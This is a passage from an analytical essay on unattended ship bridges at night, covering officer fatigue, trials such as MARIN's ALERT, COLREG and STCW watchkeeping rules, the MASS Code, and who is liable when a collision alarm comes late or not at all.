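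Much of the tiredness also starts in port. *Kairit*'s chief officer was worn out by a day of loading and a departure at ten at night, though the ship's records showed that his rest hours met the STCW rules. Sleepiness rises strongly when overtime cuts into a rest period. An empty bridge would not reduce the port work, and it would help only if the ship reached open water soon afterwards. Small coastal ships, which have two officers and call at a port every few days, seldom do. An empty bridge would mainly benefit ships on long ocean passages, whose officers have steadier routines.

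The case for an empty bridge is stronger when it comes to boredom. "Humans do not make good monitors," says Andrew Moll, MAIB's chief inspector, in Marine Industry News' *Radical rethink needed for role of human watchkeepers says MAIB*, and an empty bridge would spare crews the quiet hours of watch, which are the dullest. However, Laursen (2026) writes in *Tech Talk* that, according to the same MAIB report, people can be reluctant to use the functions that would warn them of trouble. This reluctance is as much a problem for a scheme that depends on an alarm as for an officer on watch.

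### How far the engine room is a precedent

MARIN also cites the unattended engine room as a precedent. Decades of use show that a crew can organise its work around a cabin alarm. Whether the same arrangement would work on the bridge depends on how similar bridge emergencies are to engine-room emergencies.

| | Engine fault | Approaching ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | From seconds to hours | Usually minutes, up to about half an hour |
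| What the sensors measure | The ship's own temperatures, pressures and levels | Another vessel, which they may miss |
| Dependence on other people | Slight | Heavy, because the outcome depends on what the other officer does next |
| Automatic shutdown | Stops the machine before the damage spreads | None, and stopping the ship can cause the collision |
| Who is at risk | Mainly the ship itself | Both ships |

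An engineer can arrive ten minutes after an alarm because the safety system has already stopped the engine, but a deck officer who arrives ten minutes late may miss the whole encounter with another ship. This automatic shutdown matters more than how fast the danger develops, since an engine that loses its oil pressure can wreck itself faster than two ships can meet. A designer can also calculate how quickly a bearing will overheat, but cannot calculate when a fishing boat will turn.

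An engine-room shutdown protects only the machine, and somebody on the bridge must look after a ship that can no longer steer properly. Before the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost power, its engineers had practised blackouts, but never a full one without a standby generator. *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), from the Norwegian investigation authority NSIA, found that the control system was complex and that poor training probably slowed the recovery. If the bridge is empty too, a blackout creates emergencies both there and in the engine room while the people needed to handle them are still on their way. Under ABB's B0 proposal, an engine alarm calls both an engineer and the deck officer, which is the minimum such a ship needs.

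The engine room is therefore a good precedent for waking someone by alarm, but not for what a bridge officer has to deal with afterwards.

### What projects have planned and what they have measured

Trials would have to show whether the system catches what an alert officer catches. Kalevi Tervo, who co-wrote ABB's proposal, doubts that it makes sense to require each automated function to match human performance, because people and machines differ too much. He tells Laursen that a human lookout also does undocumented tasks and uses initiative. Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant on the same Finnish-led research project, gives the example of a lookout who steps in when the officer is distracted, and thinks a digital crew member would have to be very sophisticated to do that. Tervo still supports leaving the bridge empty in good weather on the open sea, where little changes and people get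 bored.

That claim is narrower and more plausible than the one supporters need for a whole voyage. It is also harder to test, because almost nothing happens in those hours on either kind of ship.

MARIN's ALERT project addresses the question most directly. It began on 9 April 2026, and a month later its partners had started the first task, analysing what officers do on the bridge, according to MARIN's *ALERT JIP launched and open for additional participants* (2026). SWZ Maritime's *ALERT JIP researches unattended navigation spaces* (2026) described the project at the same stage on 1 June. Early participants include ABB, Lloyd's Register, the dredging firm Boskalis and the shipowner Seaspan.

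Over three years, the partners plan to define safe conditions with volunteer seafarers, simulate routes to estimate how many hours of watchkeeping could be cut, and design the alarm and the display. They will then test both in simulators and ask crews on working ships for comments. The project should end with approval for a trial at sea and a draft change to the watchkeeping rules, so results from a ship sailing with an empty bridge may not come before 2029. The partners also promise to demonstrate "how this improves overall safety", which assumes that it does. They would learn more if they decided beforehand which result would count as failure.

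A Korean project is at an equally early stage. In June 2026 the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the navigation-software company Avikus, its parent HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and ABS signed an agreement to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" on a 325,000-tonne ore carrier. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), Avikus will define how the system should work, the shipyard will examine the design changes the ship needs, and ABS will review safety. Polaris will supply data from its crews, including how long they take to respond.

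Those response times could be the study's most useful result, because the published figures for a sleeping officer are rough estimates. The partners have agreed to a concept study that ends in a technical publication, although The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* calls the project an early test of the technology. The unmanned bridge was not yet on the market in June 2026, but Jaeho Kang, one of Avikus's chief executives, expects it to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code.

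Equipment makers have measured more, but not whether an empty bridge would make ships safer. The German company Anschütz ran more than 250 collision scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord, and said in Laursen's article that every function performed excellently. Even if all of 250 scenarios succeeded, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than about 1.2% of such encounters (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 5%). One of the functions was confirmation, so a person was presumably still approving the manoeuvres.

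Robosys Automation asked people in a simulator to guess which of several courses humans had set and which its software had set. The software's courses fell in the middle of the range, while the humans' were more extreme. This makes the software easier for other officers to predict, which is an advantage, but the test does not show how often the software would fail to detect a boat or call the crew too late.

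B ZERO's trials on a real ship and the four ships of Japan's MEGURI 2040 project come closer to normal service. But when officers keep watch during a trial, they deal with what the system misses and never have to be called from a cabin, so even a perfect record shows only that software and a watch work well together. A fair test would compare keeping a normal watch with calling the crew only by alarm, on the same ocean route. On the alarm-only voyages, one officer would sleep on call while another observed silently from the bridge. Collisions are too rare to compare, so the observer could record every pass closer than the limit, every vessel the system missed and how long the called officer took to respond.

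### More rest or fewer officers

If the bridge were empty for eight hours a day, three officers could split the other 16 hours and each stand watch for five hours 20 minutes instead of eight hours. Two officers could also cover those 16 hours at eight hours each. An owner could then either give three officers more time to sleep or save money by employing only two.

The smaller crew is enough only while conditions allow an empty bridge. In fog or heavy traffic, two officers have to keep watch around the clock, 12 hours a day each, as *Kairit*'s master and chief officer were doing. Officers on that schedule would be most tired when they are needed on the bridge.

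A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this choice. It assumes that out of 100 dangerous encounters, 10 happen on the open ocean and 90 nearer the coast, where the ship keeps its watch. It also assumes that officers today miss 6% of dangerous encounters, while on the empty bridge the alarm and the called officer together miss 7%.

| Arrangement | Missed on the ocean | Missed near the coast | Total |
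| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant watch, as now | 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Empty bridge on the ocean, officers rested (coastal misses fall to 5%) | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Empty bridge on the ocean, one officer fewer (coastal misses rise to 7%) | 0.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

The empty bridge does slightly worse than a watch in both cases, yet the ship as a whole becomes safer if the officers rest and more dangerous if one of them is cut from the crew. A ship could also keep the constant watch and have the alarm call the master as well, including near the coast. If the alarm caught half of the encounters that the officers miss, the total would fall from 6 to 3. Adding the alarm may well improve safety more than removing the watch.

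Owners have not committed to giving crews more rest instead of employing fewer people. None of the statements MarineLink quotes from Polaris and its partners mentions crew numbers, while The Maritime Executive lists fewer labour hours among the study's aims. MARIN presents its project as a way to improve officers' lives, and points out that trained people leave the sea because of the working conditions and are expensive to replace. Owners therefore have a commercial reason to choose rest, though better retention saves money more slowly and less certainly than cutting a job.

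Seafarers interviewed for the Finnish-led project emphasised teamwork, which a smaller crew would weaken even when somebody is on watch. Seafarers may also have their own preferences about rest. *Kairit*'s two officers, for example, preferred watches of seven and five hours to the usual six and six.

Flag states already allow smaller crews on ships with automation. *Kairit*'s safe manning certificate allowed a crew of eight, provided the unattended engine room and the bridge controls worked. The ship had only eight cabins, although the certificate required a ninth person on some routes. The Maltese investigators listed the crew's size and the lack of cabins among the causes of the incident. If yards begin to design ships for an empty bridge and leave out a cabin, an owner who is later disappointed with the system will have nowhere to house an additional officer.

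After the incident the company changed the crew to include a third watchkeeping officer. The owners also took the ship off the Maltese register within three weeks, and the investigators suspected that the flag state's new demands were the reason. A single country that forbids crew cuts may therefore lose the ships it wants to protect. Flag states that approve an empty bridge should agree to require enough officers on board for a continuous watch, at least until experience at sea shows how often the alarm sends everyone back to the bridge.

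## Whether the law allows an empty bridge

A flag state can attach conditions to an empty bridge only if it has the power to approve one. Two treaties, COLREG and STCW, are obstacles to that approval.

Rule 5 of COLREG requires every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The lookout must allow a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision, with no exception for the open ocean or a clear night.

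STCW Regulation VIII/2 requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location. *Charting Regulatory Frameworks for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship Testing* (Ringbom, Viljanen and colleagues, 2020), a report for Finland's transport ministry, cites two further provisions from the mandatory part of the STCW Code. One says that "at no time shall the bridge be left unattended", and the other that the officer may not leave until properly relieved.

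Regulation VIII/2 requires an engineer in charge of a watch only to be "immediately available and on call" until needed in the machinery space.

Under these rules, the case against the empty bridge is simple. In the night passage nobody is looking or listening, which breaches Rule 5, and the officer is in a cabin two decks down, which breaches STCW. STCW allows engineers to be on call a few lines later, so its drafters can't have overlooked the idea. According to MySailing's *COLREGS*, it is generally understood that a vessel with no watchkeeper on the bridge cannot comply with Rule 5. Ringbom and colleagues count the presence rule among the few direct conflicts between autonomous ships and IMO's conventions, and think IMO has to resolve the conflict before any ship may operate with a periodically unattended bridge.

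### Whether sensors can keep the lookout

The best argument that Rule 5 allows an empty bridge is that it places the duty on the vessel rather than on a named person. The rule's purpose is a full appraisal of the situation, which radar may supply better in fog than an officer at the window. SOLAS also provides a precedent for electronic hearing. Because enclosed bridges made it hard for officers to hear other ships' signals, it now requires a device that picks up sounds and indicates their direction.

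But that device passes the sound on to a person. Ringbom and colleagues hold that "sight and hearing" requires human input, and that a ship relying only on software to process its camera and radar data would not comply. They maintain that this would be a breach, if only a technical one, even if every ship were autonomous and all of them communicated to keep clear of each other. The words "as well as" in Rule 5 support this reading, because they make instruments an addition to the human senses, not a substitute.

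They tentatively accept that an operator ashore can comply by watching and listening through cameras and microphones, though they want the point clarified. On this view, the sensors must send sights and sounds to a person, not only to a program. A ship that calls its operator only by alarm would therefore not comply, wherever the operator is.

Rule 2 raises a further difficulty because following the other rules does not excuse neglecting a precaution that good seamanship required, and in some circumstances a ship must depart from those rules. Ringbom and colleagues, drawing on work by the maritime lawyers Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, conclude that a human must be exercising judgement at the time. A supervised autonomous ship arguably meets this requirement if the supervisor can take control immediately, but an unsupervised one does not. An officer who needs three to 20 minutes to reach the bridge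 and understand the traffic cannot take control immediately.

That reading of Rule 2 can be challenged. The rule does not specify who must exercise the judgement, and an owner could argue that a cautious alarm limit is itself a precaution. The reading of Rule 5 is harder to challenge. Even a court that accepted electronic lookouts in principle would ask whether this one was proper. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate a fog signal or a worried radio call, so they would still fail the requirement to keep a lookout by hearing.

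### Whether an officer on call is keeping the watch

STCW assumes that the officer of the watch is responsible, and it specifies where that officer has to be. Supporters can also argue that an officer in the cabin is still the officer of the watch, who remains responsible, stays within earshot and comes when needed, much as the duty engineer does, but this does not satisfy the requirement on location.

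The argument also undermines the main reason for an empty bridge, which is to let officers rest. STCW requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24. If an officer asleep in a cabin is keeping the watch, those hours count as duty, and the officer has to find ten hours of rest in the remainder of the day. If they count as rest, nobody is keeping the watch. For seafarers on call, as when a machinery space is unattended, STCW counts the time as rest and requires compensatory rest if a call interrupts it. That provision could also cover deck officers, but only once the law allows them to be on call.

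Moving the officer closer to the bridge helps a little. An officer asleep in a chartroom bunk would satisfy the wording of the presence rule, but nobody would be keeping a lookout. An officer doing paperwork in a room that opens onto the bridge has a better legal case, because the officer is awake, in a directly associated location and about a minute from taking control. Owners who want to start within the present rules could try this arrangement, although Rule 5 and the ban on an unattended bridge would still require the officer to keep looking up from the paperwork.

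STCW applies to seafarers serving on board seagoing ships. A ship with nobody on board is therefore arguably exempt, as Ringbom and colleagues note, but a ship whose full crew is asleep below is clearly covered. The stricter rule thus applies to the ship that has someone to call, which suggests that the drafters foresaw neither kind of ship. This is a good reason to amend the convention, which still has to be followed in the meantime.

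### What a flag state may accept instead

SOLAS lets flag states accept different equipment that works at least as well as the prescribed kind, and exempt ships with novel features from several technical chapters. Flag states also decide how large a crew is enough, since SOLAS requires only that a ship be "sufficiently and efficiently manned". Some lawyers read that phrase broadly. Veal and co-authors, cited by Ringbom and colleagues, conclude that a flag state may decide that a ship needs a much smaller crew or none, or that controllers ashore meet the need.

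This freedom does not extend to the watch. SOLAS allows equivalents for a "fitting, material, appliance or apparatus", which do not include a crew. Ringbom and colleagues also point out that "manned" does not mean "attended", so a flag state that approves a small crew does not thereby allow it to leave the bridge unattended. STCW lets flag states accept equivalents in education and training but not in watchkeeping. A flag state that accepted cameras in place of an officer would use its powers under SOLAS to set aside duties in two other treaties.

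Other countries would not have to accept a flag state's exemption. A port may refuse entry to a ship whose certificate depends on one that the port state disputes, although a coastal state has less freedom to stop a ship that is only passing through its waters. Two friendly governments might agree to accept each other's ships, as the head of Australia's maritime safety authority once expected.

Ringbom and colleagues advise against regional agreements to legalise autonomous ships. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, flag states have to follow generally accepted international rules, which for shipping are mostly IMO's. Two parties to a treaty can relax it between themselves only under strict conditions, and the flag state's duties apply wherever the ship sails. They think even a non-binding IMO resolution would be more useful than a binding regional agreement.

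### The exception for trials

STCW does contain one real opening. Regulation I/13 lets a flag state authorise trials of other ways of performing watchkeeping duties, including automated ones, for a limited period. Several conditions apply:

- The flag state has to be satisfied that the trial is at least as safe as the normal arrangement.
- The trial has to follow guidelines that IMO has adopted.
- The flag state notifies IMO, and other states may object and keep the ship from taking part in the trial in their waters.
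- After a successful trial, the flag state may let the ship continue indefinitely, but only in close cooperation with IMO and with respect for other states' objections.

The negotiators had in mind experiments with a single person on watch at night, but nothing in the text confines the regulation to those.

IMO issued guidelines for trials in June 2019, in circular MSC.1/Circ.1604. The circular defines a trial as an experiment, over a limited period, with alternative methods that would be at least as safe as following the existing rules. It sets no maximum length and specifies no particular waters. It also calls for compliance with the "intent" of the mandatory rules, which is the provision most useful to supporters of an empty bridge. If the intent of the watchkeeping rules is safety, and an officer's presence is only a means to it, a sufficiently safe empty bridge could comply.

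Ringbom and colleagues find this argument plausible but doubt that it justifies departing from the treaties' plain words. The guidelines are only a committee circular, and under the law of treaties, later practice can help to interpret a text but cannot contradict it. This doubt matters mainly for COLREG. Regulation I/13 of STCW can relax only STCW's own requirements, so a ship on trial still needs a lookout by sight and hearing under COLREG. The doubt matters less for STCW because Regulation I/13 is part of that treaty, and the working group that drafted the guidelines noted that they would be the ones the regulation calls for.

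A trial in which one officer sleeps on call while another observes from the bridge would avoid most of these problems. If the observer is a qualified officer who formally holds the watch and keeps a proper lookout, the ship complies with both treaties and the trial still tests the alarm realistically. The observer would have to step in whenever safety required it, which would cut some encounters short and leave the trial with less data.

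### What governments have permitted

Officers also kept a normal watch during the first trial under the guidelines. In September 2019 the Japanese shipping company NYK ran the *Iris Leader* under software control for two periods, both in Japanese waters, while the master supervised. Japan told IMO that the regular watch had made it unnecessary to warn other ships. According to Ringbom and colleagues, no other state had conducted a trial under the guidelines as of November 2020. They thought the Japanese trial raised few legal difficulties.

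Finland's law appears to go further. PortNews' *Legislative amendment promotes automatisation tests in maritime transport* (2018) reports that a change effective from 1 July 2018 allows fixed-term exemptions of up to two years from manning and watchkeeping rules for tests in defined areas or on defined routes. The exemptions cover only Finnish ships on domestic voyages. The authority may grant one only if it does not breach Finland's international commitments, so STCW and COLREG still limit what the law permits.

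Norway, Denmark, Finland and Sweden drafted their maritime codes jointly, and Ringbom and colleagues describe Norway's legal situation as broadly similar to Finland's. Norway's best-known project, the container ship *Yara Birkeland*, was meant for national waters, where no foreign government has to agree. The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships has conceded that using autonomous ships in general international shipping would be difficult without significant changes to the rules.

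The South Korean unmanned-bridge study by Polaris Shipping and its partners is a design exercise, so it needs no exemption until a ship sails with its bridge empty. None of these cases is a precedent for leaving the bridge empty while an officer sleeps in a cabin on an international voyage.

### How the MASS Code treats a sleeping officer

IMO did not settle the question in the MASS Code and left the lookout rule as it was. The Code supplements the other conventions. Under it, autonomous ships have no privilege over conventional ones and are expected to comply with COLREG. Its chapter on navigation calls for an autonomous navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness" but does not mention a lookout, so it does not establish that such awareness can replace one.

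Chapter 14, on manning and watchkeeping, solves part of the problem for operators ashore by allowing a flag state to treat a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, so that STCW's watchkeeping rules can apply there. Ringbom and colleagues had called for this kind of shared interpretation. Oddly, an operator in another country can then count as present at the bridge, while an officer two decks below it cannot.

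The centre qualifies because people can operate the ship and keep a watch from there. An ordinary cabin is equipped for neither, though an owner might argue that an officer in one has a better claim because of being nearer. Even if the cabin had screens, an officer who was asleep could not keep a watch.

| What the Code provides | Operator awake at a console ashore | Officer asleep in a cabin |
| --- | --- | --- |
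| A remote operations centre may count as directly associated with the bridge | Fits | Does not fit, because a cabin is not such a centre |
| The ship should have an "appropriate and effective" watch | Fits | Fits only if software can keep the watch |
| Watchkeeping duties should be designed "to maintain operational attentiveness" | Fits if the work keeps the operator alert | Fits only if an officer on call has no watchkeeping duties |
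| People should always be "able and prepared to take over" | Fits | Doubtful, even with ample warning |
| Crewing should prevent fatigue and allow enough rest | Depends on the shifts | Fits if alarms are rare |

A shore centre solves the problem of where the operator is located, but an operator who is only waiting for an alarm is in much the same position as the sleeping officer, because neither is attending to the ship.

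Most of the table therefore depends on whether software can keep a watch. One argument that it can is that the Code defines an "agent" as a human or software and allows either to supervise a function. However, the stated purpose of chapter 14 is that trained, competent and experienced personnel operate the ship. Its watchkeeping rules describe how crew and remote operators may share a watch, and do not mention software. The more natural reading is that a person keeps the watch. One chapter of the Code therefore allows software to navigate without human intervention, while under another, people are expected to stay attentive on watch.

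In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) works from the draft text, finds a wider contradiction between the definition of autonomy and the requirement for human oversight, and questions whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice. This doubt goes too far for much of the ship, since an engineer can leave a pump controller alone for weeks and still be able to override it. But it is justified on the bridge, because oversight there is worth little if the overseer needs 20 minutes to understand what the software is doing.

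In a law thesis that covers the periodically unmanned bridge, Jokiranta advises companies to include enough supervision during autonomous navigation to make their systems acceptable. This is prudent legal advice, but the supervision would keep awake the person who is meant to sleep while the bridge is empty.

A flag state that reads the Code more generously still cannot use it to override STCW, because the Code is voluntary and was adopted by a committee. The record attached to a ship's safety certificate should include a "regulatory gap analysis", in which the owner identifies departures from other rules and justifies the alternatives with a risk assessment. However, the Code provides for exemptions to appear on other certificates only if those certificates are issued under SOLAS.

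### Changing the watchkeeping rule

A trial is to follow MARIN's ALERT project, and MARIN wants it approved under the 2019 guidelines, citing the paragraph that defines a trial. Its legal case would be stronger if it also relied on Regulation I/13 of STCW, which has the force of a treaty. The project has also drafted an amendment to Regulation VIII/2 of STCW that would make the trial arrangement permanent.

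The STCW Code bans leaving the bridge unattended and COLREG requires a lookout, so amending Regulation VIII/2 will not be enough without a matching change to each of these texts or an agreed interpretation of it.

The new wording could be modeled on the engineers' clause, but copying it exactly would make the rule too loose, because "immediately available and on call" sets no time limit. A rule for the bridge should require a response deadline longer than the officer's longest response time, and an approved system that keeps the lookout until the officer takes over.

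The rules on lookout will be the hardest to draft. Ringbom and colleagues observed in 2020 that IMO had never had to regulate a fully electronic lookout. Such a lookout would need standards for how well the sensors perform, how independent they are of each other, which one prevails when they disagree, and who monitors them. Ringbom had already concluded in *Regulating Autonomous Ships* (2019) that IMO's work, then just beginning, failed to address the most important and complex challenges. The MASS Code now covers remote control, alerts and overriding the software, but it sets no detection standard for an electronic lookout.

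Under IMO's road map, several IMO bodies are to review the Code, including the sub-committee for training and watchkeeping. The road map makes the Code mandatory through a new chapter of SOLAS, which would not by itself amend STCW or COLREG. IMO has also been conducting a general review of STCW since the early 2020s, which would be a natural place for a new rule on the bridge watch. But ALERT's draft is not due until the project ends in 2029, and governments would then have to adopt it and wait for it to enter into force. Until some time in the 2030s, an owner who wants to leave the bridge empty on an international voyage will probably need a trial permit, and will still have to explain who is keeping the lookout.

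## Who is answerable when an alarm comes late or not at all

Suppose that in the night passage the radar had missed one of the fishing boats, no alarm had sounded, and the cargo ship had run the boat down while the officer on call slept. People would ask who was responsible, which could mean who had a duty to act, who deserves blame, who has committed a crime, or who has to pay.

Duty, criminal guilt, financial liability and moral blame often do not fall on the same person. The master has a duty to keep the ship safe even while asleep, but may have done everything a good master would do. Prosecutors have to prove a defined offence, and a mistake is not enough for the most serious ones. The shipowner usually has to pay for the crew's negligence, even if the owner did nothing wrong. An officer who drinks while on call deserves blame even if no alarm sounds and nobody is hurt.

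### What the MASS Code assigns

The MASS Code deals mainly with duties. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's commentary *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), it does not allocate liability, so existing maritime law still determines who pays. The Code is voluntary, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful owner does.

Under paragraph 8.7.3, the human master, who is responsible in every mode of operation, should also have the means to intervene. IMO allows several masters to share a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any time. When command passes to a remote operations centre or between centres, the incoming master should have time to establish situational awareness before taking responsibility. A master asleep on board does not get this time and has to work out the situation while already responsible for it.

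Under paragraph 8.7.2, crew and remote operators should always be prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". The paragraph is about how to divide tasks between people and software, and its premise is that a ship operating without any human interaction has limitations. A failed takeover is therefore evidence against the division of tasks at least as much as against the officer. Someone who read the quoted words alone could blame the officer for any failed takeover, because the failure would show that the officer was not prepared.

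Under paragraph 10.5, companies that develop, deploy or operate the software should have mechanisms to ensure accountability, and auditors should be able to trace the software to them. On one ship, these could be a software maker, a shipowner and a company running a remote operations centre, and IMO does not rank them. Tracing a faulty program to its maker does not make the maker liable.

Under paragraph 9.10, logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including the software's decisions. The owner should keep them for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and marine investigators on request. The Code does not provide the same access for an officer accused of answering an alarm late. Hill Dickinson expects such data to become more important evidence than crew interviews, so an officer without the logs would have little evidence for their defence.

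Keeping data for thirty days is enough after a collision that everybody notices, provided someone saves it in that time. But claimants generally have two years to sue over a collision, and an officer may have ignored an alarm because of false alarms months earlier. Owners should therefore keep alarm records for at least two years.

### Knowledge and control

The central argument in the officer's defence has four steps:

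1. People deserve blame for an event only if they knew of the danger, or should have known, and could have done something about it.
2. Until the alarm sounds, an officer properly on call does not know of the danger and has no duty to look for it.
3. Without that knowledge, the officer cannot do anything about it.
4. The officer therefore does not deserve blame for what happened before the alarm.

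Much depends on whether the officer should have known about the other ship. An officer who falls asleep on watch doesn't know about it, but it was their job to know. An officer on call is excused for not knowing only if someone with the authority to approve the arrangement has done so. On an international voyage, STCW and the lookout rule still require a watch, so an officer who leaves the bridge empty without a trial permit cannot use not knowing as a defence.

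An officer who skipped the alarm test, switched off the cabin panel or left the bridge in waters marked as unsuitable is to blame for that choice, even if the officer was asleep when the danger arose. The officer had both knowledge and control when making it.

English criminal law gives some support to the argument. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of an optometrist who had not examined a boy's eyes properly and so missed signs of the condition that killed him. The court held that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned from a proper examination. An officer who was never called has a stronger case than the optometrist, because the officer neglected no examination. *Solong*'s master was in a different position, because he was on the bridge as the only lookout, with the tanker on his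 displays.

If the officer is not to blame, perhaps nobody is. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) call this a responsibility gap, in which blame seems appropriate but no individual had enough control to deserve it. They see meaningful human control as the only solution so far. It requires a person to be closely involved in the system's important decisions and expert enough to judge them. In their view, someone who decides only when and how to use a system has too little control. An officer who hands over to the software and goes to bed is in that position, so by their standard there is a responsibility gap every night the bridge is empty.

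The gap in responsibility is smaller than it looks. The officer had no control over the software's failure to detect the fishing boat, but someone chose the radar filter, someone decided how many small boats to test it on, and someone approved the ship for those waters. Each of them had time to think and could have decided otherwise. A gap remains only if all of them were careful and the software still failed. It is then reasonable to blame nobody, as when a freak wave sinks a sound ship, though the victims still need compensation. Albrecht and colleagues accept that other forms of governance can replace direct control where the risk has been shown to be low and there are no special ethical concerns.

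### Grounds for a claim or a charge

Carey (2023) observes in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* that autonomous ships will not remove liability in contract or tort (civil wrongs such as negligence).

| Who | Possible legal ground | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer | Negligence, or an offence such as endangering the ship | The officer needed a duty and a chance to act |
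| Master | The same, plus offences for breaches of COLREG | The master may have taken all reasonable precautions |
| Company | The crew's negligence, an unseaworthy ship, or an unsafe way of running it | The company can usually cap what it pays |
| Software maker | Contract, negligence or product liability | Contract terms, and proof that the software was defective |
| Classification society | Contract, or negligence in approving the system | Some courts find no duty to third parties |
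| Flag state | Its duty under the law of the sea to control its ships | Private claimants can seldom enforce that duty |

After a collision, most shipping countries apply a 1910 convention under which each ship pays in proportion to its fault. If the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss. If the bridge was empty, the missing lookout may be the easiest fault to prove. The other ship's owner would then have to show only that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision, not what was wrong with the software.

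Cargo owners mostly rely on the Hague Rules or their later versions. Under these rules, the carrier must take due care to make the ship seaworthy before it sails, including its crew and equipment, but is not liable for the crew's negligent navigation during the voyage. The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground while leaving Xiamen in 2011, after an officer had left a warning about unreliable charted depths out of the passage plan. England's Admiralty Court ruled in 2019 that the defective plan had made the ship unseaworthy, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in 2021. The shipowner therefore could not make the cargo owners share the cost of the rescue.

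Teare has since warned that the answer may be less clear if software makes the same mistake, according to The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes?* (2023). One difficulty is that English courts hold a carrier answerable for careless work by repairers it hires, but generally not for careless work by a shipbuilder before the carrier took over the ship. A fault already in the software at delivery resembles the builder's mistake, while a bad update installed later resembles the repairer's.

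The exception for negligent navigation covers the master, crew, pilots and the carrier's other "servants", and software is none of these. A carrier whose program steers badly may therefore lose a defence it would have had if a tired officer had made the same mistake. The carrier would instead have to prove that neither it nor its people were at fault.

A shipowner's claim against the software maker depends largely on their contract, which may cap the damages. Injured people may soon find it easier to claim in the European Union. A new product liability directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require proof that its maker was negligent. It covers death and injury but not property used only for work, so the family of a fisherman killed in the collision could claim under it, but the owner could not claim under it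 for the cost of a boat used only for work.

Software makers may also face claims because of a rule that protects shipowners. Under the conventions on limitation of liability, an owner, manager or operator can cap its total payment at an amount based on the ship's tonnage. It loses that right only if it caused the loss intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that the loss would probably result. Software makers generally have no such right, so someone whose losses exceed the shipowner's cap has a reason to sue them. Hill Dickinson thinks liability could extend to software developers and remote operations centres.

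Courts have disagreed about whether classification societies are liable for ships they approve. In the *Nicholas H* case, a society let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and the ship sank. The House of Lords held in 1995 that the society owed no duty of care to the owners of the lost cargo. In 2012, France's highest court upheld the conviction of the Italian society RINA over the oil spill from the tanker *Erika*. A society's liability for approving a weak alarm may therefore depend on where the victims can sue.

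### No alarm

When a fishing boat goes undetected and no alarm sounds, the argument from knowledge and control fully protects the officer if the arrangement was lawful and the officer followed the procedure. It protects the master almost as well. In Britain, a ship's owner, its master and whoever is in charge of it can be prosecuted if the ship breaches COLREG, but each has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. A master who had tested the alarm, kept to the approved waters and reported earlier faults would have a good case.

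The company that owns the ship is the most likely to pay, because the ship had no lookout and the company chose to rely on the sensors. Its managers also deserve blame if they knew that nobody had tested whether the system detects small boats. The software maker may be liable for a defect. The classification society and the flag state may also be answerable if they accepted the system without that test.

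It may be hard to establish later who accepted what. Liam Talbot of the marine engineers' institute IMarEST proposes in its *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (2026) that the industry should be able to trace each of the Code's requirements to the people who provide the evidence for it and the people who accept that evidence. If a system failed to detect a boat, people could then identify who had vouched for its detection rate.

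The ship's own evidence may be poor as well. If a filter removed the boat's echo, neither the log of tracked targets nor a recording of the radar display will show the boat. Owners should therefore store some of the unfiltered radar data, or nobody will be able to tell whether the radar failed to detect the boat or the software discarded its echo.

### An alarm too late to act on

An officer who needs 20 minutes to respond but is called 12 minutes before the closest point of approach has no useful control. Blame belongs to whoever set a 12-minute alarm limit while allowing the officer to sleep. Both numbers should be in the company's documents, so a claimant could show that managers had the facts and failed to compare them. That is good evidence of negligence, though probably not of the recklessness that would remove the cap on the company's liability. A classification society or flag state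 that approved the two numbers together made the same mistake.

The software maker may share liability if it promised a longer warning than the system gave. If the warning was short because the other ship turned suddenly, that ship's owner may have to bear much of the loss.

An officer who arrives late may also choose the wrong manoeuvre. English courts have long been lenient about decisions made in a sudden emergency. After the *Bywell Castle* sank the *Princess Alice* in the Thames in 1878, killing about 650 people, the Court of Appeal did not blame the *Bywell Castle* for a wrong last-minute helm order, because the *Princess Alice* had created the danger. A company whose own late alarm created the danger could not expect the same leniency, although the officer personally has a better claim to it.

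### An alarm answered slowly

An officer can deserve blame for responding slowly, depending on how much of the delay they could have avoided. An officer who takes nine minutes to wake up and reach the controls has met the standard if the owner allowed ten, even if someone was needed there in five.

An officer who heard the alarm and went back to sleep is at fault. British law makes it an offence for a seafarer to endanger a ship by neglecting a duty, and if someone died, the officer could be charged with manslaughter. The company would still normally pay compensation, since employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work.

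The company may be at fault too. After a fire destroyed the car carrier *Eurasian Dream*, an English court held in 2002 that the ship had been unseaworthy, partly because its master and crew had too little training and no suitable manuals for fighting a fire on such a ship. A court could reason similarly about officers who had never practised being woken to deal with another ship when the encounter was already under way. The master is answerable if the standing orders did not make clear who should respond to an alarm, or if the master knew that the officer was exhausted and did not change the watch arrangements.

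### An alarm dismissed after many false ones

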